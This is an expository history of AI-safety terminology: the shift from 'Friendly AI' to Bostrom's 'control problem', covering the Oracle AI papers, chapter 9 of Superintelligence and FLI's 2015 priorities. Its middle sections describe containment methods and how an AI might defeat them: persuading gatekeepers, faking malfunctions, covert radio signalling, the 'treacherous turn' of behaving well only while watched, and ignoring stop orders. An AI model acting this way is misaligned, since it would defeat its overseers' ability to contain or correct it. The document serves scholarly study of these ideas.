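# How "the control problem" became a standard name for AI risk, 2013–2016

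## What the problem was called before 2014

The control problem is the problem of how to control what a superintelligence would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it that name in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and he meant it to cover both limiting such a machine's powers and shaping its goals. By then a small group of researchers and writers had been working on the problem for more than a decade, and most of them called their subject "Friendly AI", a term Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2001. In the two years or so after the book appeared, the older term became less common, while Bostrom's phrase, and the language of control in general, spread to research institutes and newspapers.

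The fixed phrase "the control problem" and general talk of control spread separately. The phrase has a particular meaning, while talk of control includes any wording about humans keeping or losing control of machines and goes back at least to the 1950s. A headline about controlling AI is therefore weak evidence that its writer had picked up anything from Bostrom.

### Who was worried in 2013, and about what

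A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general cognitive domains. A chess program does not qualify, because it outperforms people at only one task. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence. Most writers imagine it starting with a system that improves its own design, then uses the improved design to improve itself again. An existential risk is a risk that something will destroy humanity or permanently and drastically limit its future.

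Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) summarized how these ideas fit together in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, a seven-page article for the philosophy journal *Think*. They gave two reasons why machines might overtake people suddenly. The first is a "computing overhang". If hardware keeps getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write, whoever finally writes it will have enough computing power to run a huge population of copies, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. The second is self-improvement, since an AI as good as its makers at designing AI could redesign itself.

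Speed alone would do no harm if the machine had the right goals. But almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Muehlhauser and Bostrom gave the example of an AI whose only aim is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an open question in mathematics. It would seek the resources that people live on, foresee that people would object, and treat them as an obstacle. Muehlhauser and Bostrom proposed building human (or at least humane) values into the machine's goals from the start, and they called a machine with such goals "Friendly AI".

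Muehlhauser and Bostrom counted two institutes as working most directly on the problem, and each of them ran one. Muehlhauser was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky had founded in 2000 under another name. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston-area organisation that became important to this history from 2015, was not founded until 2014. The field was so small that the people at these two institutes largely determined what the subject was called.

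### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky brought the term "Friendly AI" into use with a document called *Creating Friendly AI*. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum he started, defines a Friendly AI as a superintelligence that produces good outcomes rather than harmful ones. Contributors last revised the entry substantially in 2014, so it is a fair record of the older usage. In the entry, the capital letter marks "Friendly" as a term of art for an AI that promotes humane values. Such an AI need not be personable or even sentient.

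In the autumn of 2009, contributors to the wiki argued over whether the opposite of "Friendly" should be written "unfriendly", "Unfriendly" or "unFriendly". One doubted that the question was worth anyone's time. Another replied that the lower-case word showed exactly the kind of misunderstanding that could cause human extinction. A third raised it with Yudkowsky at a meetup and reported that, as far as he could recall, Yudkowsky favoured the capital F.

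They also disagreed about what made a machine Friendly. One contributor imagined an AI that tosses a fair coin, then wipes out humanity on heads and solves a mathematical conjecture on tails, and asked whether it would count as Friendly if the coin landed tails, since its effect would then be positive. Another contributor answered that a system should be judged by what you can expect of it, not by how things happen to turn out. The first contributor had wanted the definition to say this. So a Friendly AI had to be reliable, meaning that people had good grounds to trust it in advance.

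"Friendly AI" was also shorthand for Friendly AI theory, the field that studied how to build such a machine. The wiki's contributors used "open problems in Friendly AI" to mean problems in mathematics, computer science or philosophy that someone must solve to build a Friendly AI, but plausibly not to build a superintelligence with random values.

The field of Friendly AI was narrower than its name suggests. Its contributors assigned the safety of roughly human-level machines mainly to machine ethics, a separate literature on getting less powerful systems to behave ethically. They also noted that some machines, such as a safe question-answering system, might be neither Friendly nor Unfriendly. The term described the kind of machine its users hoped to build, and it did not obviously cover the locks and off-switches that might contain a machine with the wrong goals.

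Outsiders met the subject under the same name. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, in a version dating from 17 September 2014 or later, opens with a hypothetical AI that would have "a positive rather than negative effect on humanity". Its editors credited Yudkowsky with the term and relied on the standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which summarises his proposal that designers should build in friendliness from the start. In the second paragraph, they warned readers that "friendly" did not have its everyday meaning.

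Critics also used the name. The editors cited Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman of *The New Atlantis*, a technology journal, who put "friendly" in quotation marks and argued that no advance in software could guarantee friendly behaviour, because computing power cannot resolve the difficulties of ethics.

Bostrom's book had been out for about two months by then, yet the editors presented him as a contributor to friendly AI and quoted him saying that a superintelligence needs "human friendly" goals. The phrase "control problem" does not appear in the article, and the closest wording is a passing mention of a "difficult-to-control impact on human society". The editors had had little time to take account of the book, but a reader who looked the subject up that autumn would have found it called "friendly AI".

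### The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

Yudkowsky's institute, until then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, changed its name on 30 January 2013. The stated reasons do not indicate that the change was an early step away from "Friendly AI".

MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University, a separate organisation, had acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before. As part of the deal the institute agreed to take a new name, so that people would stop confusing the two. "Singularity" was the word that had to go. (The term refers to the point at which runaway machine intelligence makes the future unrecognisable, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made it famous.)

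The staff expected some people to complain that the new name, "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", gives little idea of what the institute does, but their market research suggested that this was an advantage. Researchers in particular said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and they warned that an organisation's work can change. The staff listed the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory among their models. They also thought the new name suited their shift towards technical research, now that they had handed their training in rational thinking to a sister organisation and the Summit to Singularity University.

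The announcement does not discuss what to call the field, and it mentions neither "Friendly AI" nor control. The staff kept their mission, "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", and they kept the term "Friendly AI" too. The same year, Muehlhauser (2013), in *Friendly AI research as effective altruism*, recommended the field under that name to effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. However, the researchers disliked partisan-sounding names, and "Friendly AI" was at least as open to that complaint as "Singularity".

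### Control before Bostrom

The word "control" was also used in this context as early as 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists a lecture that the mathematician Alan Turing gave that year in its timeline of early arguments about dangerous machines. Turing expected that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and he added: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

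The first worked-out argument that people could lose control of their machines came from Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course. He pointed to programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of training. He wrote that these programs had already escaped "the completely effective control" of the people who made them.

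Wiener's main concern was speed. An operator with a working off-switch may still be helpless if he learns too late that he should use it. Wiener compared him to a patient whose muscles are sound but who cannot sense where his limbs are, and so falls over. He also described a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output. The owner may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they must be very sure that its purpose is the one they truly want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

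Wiener argued that the less people can do to stop a machine, the more depends on the purpose they gave it. This covers a good part of what Bostrom would later call "the control problem". Wiener's argument did not require superintelligence, because he thought that machines no cleverer than their makers could still escape human oversight if they were faster.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, contributed the idea of superintelligence and described the remedy in two ways. One was in terms of goals. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, and thought it important to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings".

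The better-known passage comes from Good (1966), a paper that later writers usually date to 1965 and quote for the phrase "intelligence explosion". Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The proviso is odd because a machine willing to tell people how to control it already has the right disposition, so Good's control depends on something very like friendliness. A piece in Gizmodo pointed out that people who quote the passage often leave the proviso out.

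Mainstream AI researchers also used the word "control", though mostly to describe other people's fears. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel of 25 researchers on the long-term future of AI. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was a member. AAAI wanted the panel partly to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences".

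The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, and its chairs published an interim report that August. The report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), summarised one group's work under the heading "Pace, Concerns, Control", to which AAAI's web page adds "Guidelines". The members traced the idea of losing control mostly to novels, films and futurists. They were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control, and suggested that AI scientists explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

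They still saw value in more research on verifying how complex systems behave, to minimize unexpected outcomes, and some of them wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" before further debate. But to this audience in 2009, "loss of control" meant a popular fear. When AI researchers were later presented with a problem that had "control" in its name, they already knew the word, and some of them associated it with science fiction.

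### The Oracle AI papers

The closest precursor to the phrase "the control problem" came from Oxford. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined a deliberately modest proposal, an "Oracle AI" that does nothing in the world except answer questions. They set out to "analyse and critique various methods of control" and concluded that such a machine might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In closing, they reportedly refer to "the OAI-control problem", where OAI stands for Oracle AI.

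The prefix matters, because it confines the phrase to one kind of machine. What "control" took in can be seen in a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which cites the longer one as a work of 2011 and so probably dates from about the same time. It sorts the methods into three types:

- Capability control restricts what the machine can do or know. Its keepers might shut it in a bunker without manipulators, allow it only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined", or reset it after every run.
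- Motivational control works on what the machine wants, through explicit rules, a utility function (a formal ranking of outcomes) or training by reward.
- Checks and balances are ways to catch a machine that has started to misbehave. Testers might verify a random sample of its answers, choosing the sample only after it has answered, or put one question to several different oracles that cannot communicate.

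Confinement alone does not meet the paper's standard of safety, because an oracle could persuade someone to let it out. Yudkowsky had played a boxed AI in five experiments, with $10 going to any gatekeeper who kept him in, and he persuaded three of the five to release him. A superintelligence should be more persuasive. But a safe oracle still looks like an easier goal than a safe AI that acts on its own. Libertarians and communists would each want a free-acting AI to have their own values, but they could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

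According to the paper's discussion of motivation, anyone who could completely solve "the motivational control problem" would have solved the whole problem of the oracle: "we would have a friendly AI". A citation to Yudkowsky's 2001 work follows. So the two terms were compatible at FHI around 2011 or 2012, because "control problem", with a qualifier in front, meant a difficulty, and "friendly AI" meant what you would have after overcoming the hardest part of it. "Capability control", which Bostrom would keep, was also already in use. The unqualified phrase "the control problem", applied to superintelligence in general, seems to have been rare or absent in print before July 2014.

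### Bostrom's own wording on the eve of the book

Bostrom was talking about control by 2013, a year before his book came out. That July, the electronics magazine Elektor ran an item titled *Can We Control Superior Artificial Intelligence?*, which reported his view that people should take seriously how hard it would be to control a system far more intelligent than they are. Neither the headline nor the summary of his view uses the phrase "the control problem".

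The article in *Think* supports the same conclusion. Muehlhauser and Bostrom called the danger "AI risk" and the remedy "Friendly AI". They never used "the control problem", though they wrote several times of a transition from human control to machine control, meaning a change in who steers the future. They discussed confinement mainly as an objection to their case, namely that people could simply keep a dangerous AI off the internet. They replied that this sets human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and that one careful team gains only a delay, since less careful teams will be close behind. They accepted that confinement might help as an extra precaution during development, and listed safe ways to confine powerful AIs as a topic for technical research. But they did not call confinement or the shaping of goals a method of control, as the Oracle AI papers had.

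In late 2013 Bostrom was most likely using both "Friendly AI" and "the control problem", and had probably not yet presented the second to the public as the name of the whole difficulty. The print issue of *Think* appeared in March 2014, the year of *Superintelligence*, but the article had gone online on 17 December 2013. The book came out less than seven months later, so Bostrom must have written much of it by that December. His co-author on the article ran MIRI, where "Friendly AI" was the house term, so the title may reflect the co-author's preference as much as Bostrom's.

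## What Superintelligence meant by the control problem

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. The book uses the phrase "the control problem" in its opening fable, its preface, and the title of chapter 9.

### The fable and the preface

In the fable, some sparrows tired of building nests decide to find an owl chick and raise it as a helper. A one-eyed sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should learn to tame owls before they bring one home. The elder replies that taming an owl sounds very hard and finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with the egg. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming, with no owl to practise on. They worry that the flock will return with an egg "before a solution to the control problem had been found". Bostrom dedicated the book to Scronkfinkle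 and his followers. In August 2014 the publisher posted the fable on its blog as *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, where people who had not bought the book could read the phrase.

None of the sparrows suggests a cage. They talk about taming and domesticating, which change what an animal is inclined to do.

In the preface, Bostrom defines the control problem as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do", just after saying that people could in principle build a superintelligence that protected human values. He thinks the problem looks quite difficult and that people will probably get only one chance at it. A page later he describes work on it as shaping the starting conditions to get "a survivable and beneficial outcome". His definition leaves open whether people control the machine's conduct by restricting what it can do or by shaping its goals.

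The publisher's summary of *Superintelligence* contains a warning about a machine "possibly beyond our control" and a question about how people could achieve a "controlled detonation" of the intelligence explosion, but it does not contain the phrase "the control problem."

### Two agency problems

Chapter 9 starts from chapter 8's conclusion that catastrophe may be the default result of an intelligence explosion. Bostrom asks how the sponsor of a superintelligence project could make sure that the machine would carry out the sponsor's goals. He borrows his framework from economics, where a principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act in its interest. On the website of IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, the legal scholar John Danaher explained this with the example of a buyer who hires someone to find a house. The buyer cannot tell how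 many houses the agent looked at, and the agent, who will never live there, mostly wants the fee.

A project to build a superintelligence has two problems of this kind. The first is between the sponsor, which might be one person or all of humanity, and the developers, who might not act in the sponsor's interest. Bostrom regards this problem as familiar. Sponsors can check the backgrounds of key staff, track every change to the software and bring in independent monitors. These precautions cost money and slow the work, so the people running a project may skimp on them if they believe they are in a close race.

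The other problem arises between the project and the system it builds, with the superintelligence as the agent. Bostrom thinks this problem will require new techniques. Engineers usually learn to trust a new technology by testing it on a small scale, then releasing it gradually and stopping if something goes wrong. This does not work on a machine that can plan strategically, because it has a reason to behave well while it is weak and people are watching, whatever its goals are, and it can change its behaviour once nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this change "the treacherous turn". Since a record of good behaviour proves little, the project must have its control methods in place before the machine becomes superintelligent, and they must work in the first machine to get that far.

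Bostrom mostly uses "the control problem" for the problem between the project and its machine, but not consistently. In the summary at the head of the chapter, he defines it as "the unique principal–agent problem" that comes with creating a superintelligent agent. He also uses the name only for this problem in an exhibit that compares it with the one between the sponsor and its developers. But in the text between the summary and the exhibit, he writes, "We can divide this control problem into two parts," and one of those parts is the sponsor's problem with its developers.

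Early readers used "the control problem" in both a narrow and a wide sense. In his commentary for IEET, Danaher used the name only for the problem with the machine. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for a LessWrong reading group that met online in late 2014, used it for both problems. In the wide sense, vetting a laboratory's staff would count as work on the control problem. The definition in the book's preface favours the narrow sense, because a disloyal programmer has nothing to do with how a superintelligence behaves.

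### Limiting what the machine can do

Bostrom sorts the possible solutions into two classes. Capability control limits what a superintelligence can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants to do. Each class contains four methods, and he finds weaknesses in all eight.

Boxing confines the machine so that it can affect the world only through a few approved channels. Physical boxing takes away robotic arms and anything else it could use to move objects. It also requires a metal mesh to block radio signals, which a machine with no arms might still send by shuffling electrons in its circuits. Bostrom points out how easily a designer could have missed this, and wonders how many similar oversights remain. Informational boxing cuts the machine off from networks and restricts what it can tell its keepers, perhaps to typed text or to "yes" and "no". The keepers are then the weak point, as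 Yudkowsky's experiments with a boxed AI had suggested. A machine in total isolation would be useless, and the isolation would end as soon as anyone studied it. The machine might, for instance, fake a malfunction to influence whoever came to inspect it.

Incentive methods put the machine in a setting where cooperation serves its own ends. One version relies on social penalties. A charitable foundation obeys the law partly to avoid fines or closure, and a superintelligence might behave well for similar reasons, but only while others are strong enough to punish it. Another version uses secret sequences of numbers as reward tokens. The builders make the machine value these tokens and arrange its preferences so that the next token is always worth 99% of all the satisfaction it can still get. Everything after that token adds up to only 1%, so the machine has little reason to take risks for a long-term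 plan. Bostrom supposes that rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating less than 1%. A machine that maximizes its expected satisfaction would then always cooperate.

The scheme can fail if the machine does not trust people to keep rewarding it. It also assumes that people can tell whether the machine's work is good for them. Danaher, in the IEET commentary, found the label "incentive" slightly confusing because the method seemed to overlap with motivation selection. He had a point, because the tokens affect a machine only if its builders have first made it want them. Bostrom himself presents the scheme as a combination of the two classes.

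Stunting limits the machine's intellect by running it on slow hardware with little memory or by restricting its information. A machine that is stunted too little may find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one that is stunted too much is just ordinary software. Restricting information is also difficult. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that has access only to facts about peptide chemistry. It might infer a good deal about scientific instruments and the society that built them from what the database includes and leaves out.

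Tripwires are tests that shut the machine down when they detect signs of danger. One example is a fake Ethernet port that leads to an off-switch. If a machine that is supposed to have no interest in the internet tries to connect, it triggers the switch. Other tripwires would detect an unexpectedly fast gain in ability or a change in how the machine represents its own goals. Tripwires add no safety if impatient managers simply switch the system back on after a shutdown.

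### Shaping what the machine wants

The simplest way to select a machine's motives is to write them down, which Bostrom calls direct specification. The traditional example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 story. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. But the law does not define "harm" or specify how to weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, Danaher (2014) imagined a robot that obeys the law by putting everyone into an induced coma.

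Giving the machine a single goal instead of rules does not remove the difficulty. A programmer who wanted it to maximize pleasure over pain would have to define pleasure in computer code. If the definition were slightly wrong, the machine might fill the universe with computations that met it but involved no feeling.

Domesticity means giving the machine goals that limit the scale of its ambitions and activities, so its builders only need to specify good behaviour in one narrow situation. They still have to define a small effect on the world in a way that matches what people would regard as small.

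Under indirect normativity, the builders specify a process for finding a standard rather than choosing one themselves, and they build the machine to carry out the process and adopt the result. For example, they might tell it to do what people would have wanted it to do if they had thought about the matter long enough. Bostrom considers this approach very important because it could hand much of the difficult thinking to the superintelligence.

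Augmentation begins with a mind that already has acceptable motives, such as a human being's, and makes it more intelligent. This doesn't help a team programming an AI from scratch, and the process might corrupt the motives that made the mind a good candidate. Danaher added that any flaws in the original mind would grow with its powers, so augmenting Florence Nightingale might turn out wonderfully, but augmenting Hitler would be a nightmare.

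### One machine, eight methods

Suppose a laboratory builds a superintelligent system to answer questions and wants to ask it how to cure malaria. Bostrom calls such a system an oracle, as his colleagues did in the earlier Oxford papers. The laboratory would do something different under each of his eight methods.

| Method | What the laboratory would do |
|---|---|
| Boxing | Keep the oracle off every network, inside a metal mesh, and let it send out nothing except text. |
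| Incentives | Release a reward token that the oracle values after each answer that the staff judge to be honest. |
| Stunting | Run the oracle on slow hardware and give it only the data that a malaria researcher would need. |
| Tripwires | Install a fake network port that shuts the oracle down if it tries to connect. |
| Direct specification | Write a complete set of rules for truthful and harmless answers into the oracle's code. |
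| Domesticity | Give the oracle the goal of answering this one question with a fixed amount of computation, while otherwise affecting the world as little as possible. |
| Indirect normativity | Give the oracle the goal of answering as the staff would have wished if they had thought about it long and hard. |
| Augmentation | Start with a trustworthy human malaria researcher in place of a new machine, and raise her intelligence until she can answer. |

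The laboratory could combine methods. Bostrom thinks boxing and domesticity fit together naturally, since a machine that is both unable and unmotivated to leave its box is safer than one that is only one or the other. In chapter 10 he also discusses the Oxford papers' idea of putting the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. They might not all tell the same lie, so agreement between them suggests that the answer is true.

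Someone working on Friendly AI would have asked whether people had good reason, before they switched the oracle on, to trust that its effects would be good. The four methods of motivation selection are meant to provide such reasons, so here "Friendly AI" and "the control problem" cover much the same work. Boxing, stunting and tripwires only make a machine less dangerous if it is not Friendly. A laboratory that kept an indifferent oracle in a secure box and got its malaria cure would have controlled the oracle without building a Friendly AI. The LessWrong contributors had allowed for this case when they noted that a safe question-answering system might be neither Friendly nor Unfriendly.

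The names also differ in whose goals the machine serves. A Friendly AI has good effects by definition, but in chapter 9 the aim is a superintelligence that realizes the goals of its sponsor, who could be anyone. Bostrom points out that even an oracle that works exactly as intended would give its operator immense power, which the operator might not use for the common good.

In chapter 11, on worlds with many powerful machines, Bostrom writes that anyone who had solved the control problem in full generality could build an agent to pursue whatever final goal they chose. A state could use motivation selection to make its police, army and civil service uniformly loyal. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thought that a state could use such loyalty to uphold a liberal constitution or to set up a permanent totalitarian regime. A controlled superintelligence is therefore a Friendly AI only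 if its sponsor's goals are good. A dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would have solved the control problem, at least from his own point of view, but would not have built a Friendly AI.

Bostrom's "control" also differs from the everyday word because it does not require anyone to stay in command. A system he calls a "sovereign" has an open-ended mandate and pursues its goals without waiting for orders. If its builders gave it the goals they intended, they have controlled what it does, even if they can never stop it. A "genie" carries out one command and then waits for the next. Bostrom thinks its apparent safety advantage, that its owner could order it to stop, is largely an illusion, because the genie will ignore that order if carrying out the first command has become its final goal.

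### Did the phrase mean containment?

In *Superintelligence*, the control problem covers both limiting what an AI can do (capability control) and shaping its goals (motivation selection). Readers could easily take it to mean only containment, because in ordinary English "control problem" suggests locks, guards and off-switches. Chapter 9 also gives more space to capability control, with about nine pages in the hardback compared with about five on motivation selection, and the metal mesh and the fake port are easier to remember than indirect normativity.

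Bostrom's choice of labels may have contributed. The Oxford papers on oracles had paired "capability control" with "motivational control". He kept the first label but changed the second to "motivation selection", so the word "control" remained only in the name of the containment methods. He did not mean to narrow the word's meaning. In chapter 9, he writes that motivation selection methods "aim to control what [the superintelligence] wants to do".

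The rest of the book leaves little doubt that the phrase covered values as well. At the start of chapter 12, Bostrom calls capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure" and says people will have to master motivation selection unless they plan to keep superintelligence bottled up forever. Earlier, he advises readers to treat physical confinement as "icing on the cake" and points out that a severely stunted AI, though safe, solves nothing, because some other system could still set off an intelligence explosion.

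Chapters 12 and 13, which together take up more than forty pages, are about giving a machine values. Chapter 12 deals with what Bostrom calls the value-loading problem, which is how to get an artificial agent to pursue a value as a final goal. He imagines a programmer who hopes to "solve the control problem by endowing the AI with a final goal" and who chooses happiness as that goal. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it, and the definition must eventually come down to mathematical operations and the contents of memory registers rather than other human concepts.

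Timing is also a problem, because a machine that is not yet intelligent may be unable to represent happiness at all, while a superintelligent one may resist any change to its goals. Bostrom considers a compromise in which the machine starts with simple, temporary goals and receives its real ones when it can represent them. The builders could use capability control to limit the machine's powers until they have made the switch.

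The approach he treats in most detail is value learning, in which the machine uses its own intelligence to find out what it should value. He imagines that someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and gives the machine the goal of realizing whatever the paper describes. The machine does not know what the paper says, but it can make sensible guesses from other things people have written and done. "Minimize injustice and unnecessary suffering" is more likely to be on the paper than "cover all lakes with plastic shopping bags". As long as the machine thinks the paper probably describes something involving human welfare, it has a reason not to wipe out humanity while it is still learning.

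Bostrom also gives a formula for an ideal value learner. Lightly rewritten, it tells the machine to choose the action *y* that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ_w P(w | E, y) × [ Σ_U U(w) × P(V(U) | w) ]

Here *w* is a way the world might turn out, *E* is the machine's evidence, and P(w | E, y) is the probability of that world given the evidence and the action *y*. Each *U* is a candidate set of values, written as a function that scores every world, and V(U) is the statement that *U* is the right set, the one in the envelope. The machine scores each possible world by each candidate set of values, giving more weight to candidates that are more likely to be right and to worlds that its action makes more likely. No real computer could carry out the full calculation, and Bostrom considers it an open question how to define V, the test for the right values. The formula is the most technical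 part of his discussion of the control problem, and it deals only with goals.

In chapter 13, Bostrom moves from how to load values to which values to load. One option he examines is "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that the machine should act on what humanity would want after thinking longer and better.

Bostrom was still using "control" broadly a few years later. In slides from January 2017, he named "scalable control" as one of three problems to solve for a good outcome (Bostrom, 2017). His list of technical research agendas included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour.

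### "Friendly" and "singularity" in the book

Bostrom also kept the older vocabulary of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI. Two sentences after defining the control problem in the preface, he warns that "unfriendly superintelligence" would prevent people from replacing it. In a table of tripwires, he describes the moment when an "unfriendly AI" first decides to hide its intentions. In chapter 12, he writes that an agent must be "fundamentally friendly" before it can reflect on its own agency, because afterwards it will resist attempts to change it. He uses a small *f* each time, although LessWrong contributors had argued about the capital letter. In these passages, "friendly" describes a machine with good goals, and "the control problem" refers to the difficulty of getting one. The Oxford papers on oracles had used the two terms in much the same way.

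Bostrom also presents Friendly AI as a proposal, in a box titled "An AI that wants to be friendly", which summarizes a design by Yudkowsky. The machine starts with the goal of bringing about a property *F*. It has almost no information about *F*, except that its programmers are probably trying to describe *F* when they talk about "friendliness". They supply hypotheses, such as that misleading the programmers is unfriendly, and the machine treats these as very likely but open to revision. It also tries to follow what the programmers meant to tell it, so it should correct their typing errors and, eventually, their deeper confusions. If all goes well, the machine becomes friendlier as it becomes more intelligent.

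The box is part of the discussion of value learning, one of several approaches to loading values that Bostrom considers. Readers of Muehlhauser and Bostrom's article in *Think* would have taken Friendly AI to be the remedy for AI risk as a whole. In the book, Friendly AI is one possible way of solving part of the control problem.

In chapter 1, Bostrom complains that people have used "singularity" in many confused senses and that it has picked up techno-utopian associations. He says he will drop it "in favor of more precise terminology", meaning "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence". He makes no comparable complaint about "Friendly AI" in the preface, chapter 9 or the box on Yudkowsky's design, and he does not explain there why he preferred to speak of control. Good's remark about the last invention may have influenced him. Bostrom quotes it soon after dropping "singularity", including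 the proviso about keeping the machine "under control".

In its catalogue entry for the paperback of *Superintelligence* (2016), Oxford University Press listed chapter titles that do not match the printed book and probably come from an early plan. Chapter 4, "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion" in print, is "Singularity Dynamics" in the list, and chapter 15, "Crunch time" in print, is "Nut-Cutting Time". Chapter 9 is "The control problem" in both. If the list comes from an early plan, Bostrom had chosen that name while he was still using "singularity" in a chapter title.

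## The heading "Control" in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research priorities

Six months after *Superintelligence* came out, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter on AI research, signed by some of the best-known people in the field. A paper attached to the letter sorted the technical work into four areas, the fourth of which was "Control". The heading covered only part of what Bostrom called the control problem, though it looks like a sign that his language had reached AI researchers. It drew at least as much on two other discussions, one about autonomous weapons and the other among AI researchers about losing control of their systems.

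### The letter, the paper and the survey

FLI held a private conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, paid for it. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) reported that the research priorities came out of this meeting. Ó hÉigeartaigh ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn had also helped to found.

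Galef (2015) announced the letter on FLI's website on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. CSER posted the full text the same day in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) and counted over 70 signatories.

The letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. The first two paragraphs cover AI's recent successes and the benefits it might bring, including the end of disease and poverty. In the third, the letter recommends research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial" and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It mentions "potential pitfalls" but does not name any. The letter does not use the terms "superintelligence" or "existential risk", and "control" appears only in "control theory", an engineering field it lists as related to AI.

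Such mild wording probably made it easier for people who disagreed about the danger to sign the same letter. *AI Magazine*, published by the scientific society AAAI, reprinted it in winter 2015 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and listed the earliest signatories in order. The first five were all senior AI researchers, including Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel that was sceptical about any large-scale loss of control. The three founders of the AI company DeepMind came next, and the deep-learning pioneers Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio followed soon after. Bostrom was 45th and Yudkowsky 48th. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time of the reprint, and FLI's website now shows 11,251 signatures.

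Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted the paper attached to the letter. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Dewey was a research fellow at FHI, Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was FLI's president. The earliest dated version, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), is twelve pages long and carries the date 23 January. They published a revised version under the same title in the issue of *AI Magazine* that contained the letter (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). In February 2016, when the letter had over 8,000 signatures, they also posted the article on arXiv, an online archive of research papers (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016).

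FLI also compiled a much longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. It repeats most of the paper's text and adds long lists of questions from people at FLI, along with material from MIRI. The survey is undated but is probably from early 2015, since the compilers wanted it to give ideas to "potential grantees".

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and a signatory of the letter, made such grants possible. On 15 January he announced a $10 million donation, to be administered by FLI, for research that would carry out the letter's recommendations. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, quoted his reasons, which were that "AI safety is important" and that he wanted to support research "aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity". In these remarks Musk spoke of safety and benefit and did not use the word "control".

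### Four headings

The priorities paper covers much more than the danger of runaway machines. In its short-term part, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discuss unemployment, privacy, and who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes. They then turn to computer science and ask how a system might fail to behave as people intend. They divide the research into four areas:

- Verification is about how to prove that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
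- Validity is about how to make sure that a system that meets its formal requirements does not behave in unwanted ways. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security is about how to stop unauthorised people from deliberately manipulating the system. The paper has no question here, but FLI's survey supplies one: "How can I prevent unauthorized access?"
- Control is about how to give people meaningful control over a system after it starts running. ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?")

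In their textbook, Russell and Peter Norvig had used a robot vacuum cleaner as an example of a validity failure, and the same robot can illustrate all four areas. Suppose its designer tells it to clean up as much dirt as possible. Verification would show that the software pursues this goal. But the robot can dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again and again. This is a failure of validity, because the designer should have asked for a clean floor. Security would stop a stranger from taking over the robot through the owner's home network. Control would let the owner switch the robot off while it was dumping dirt.

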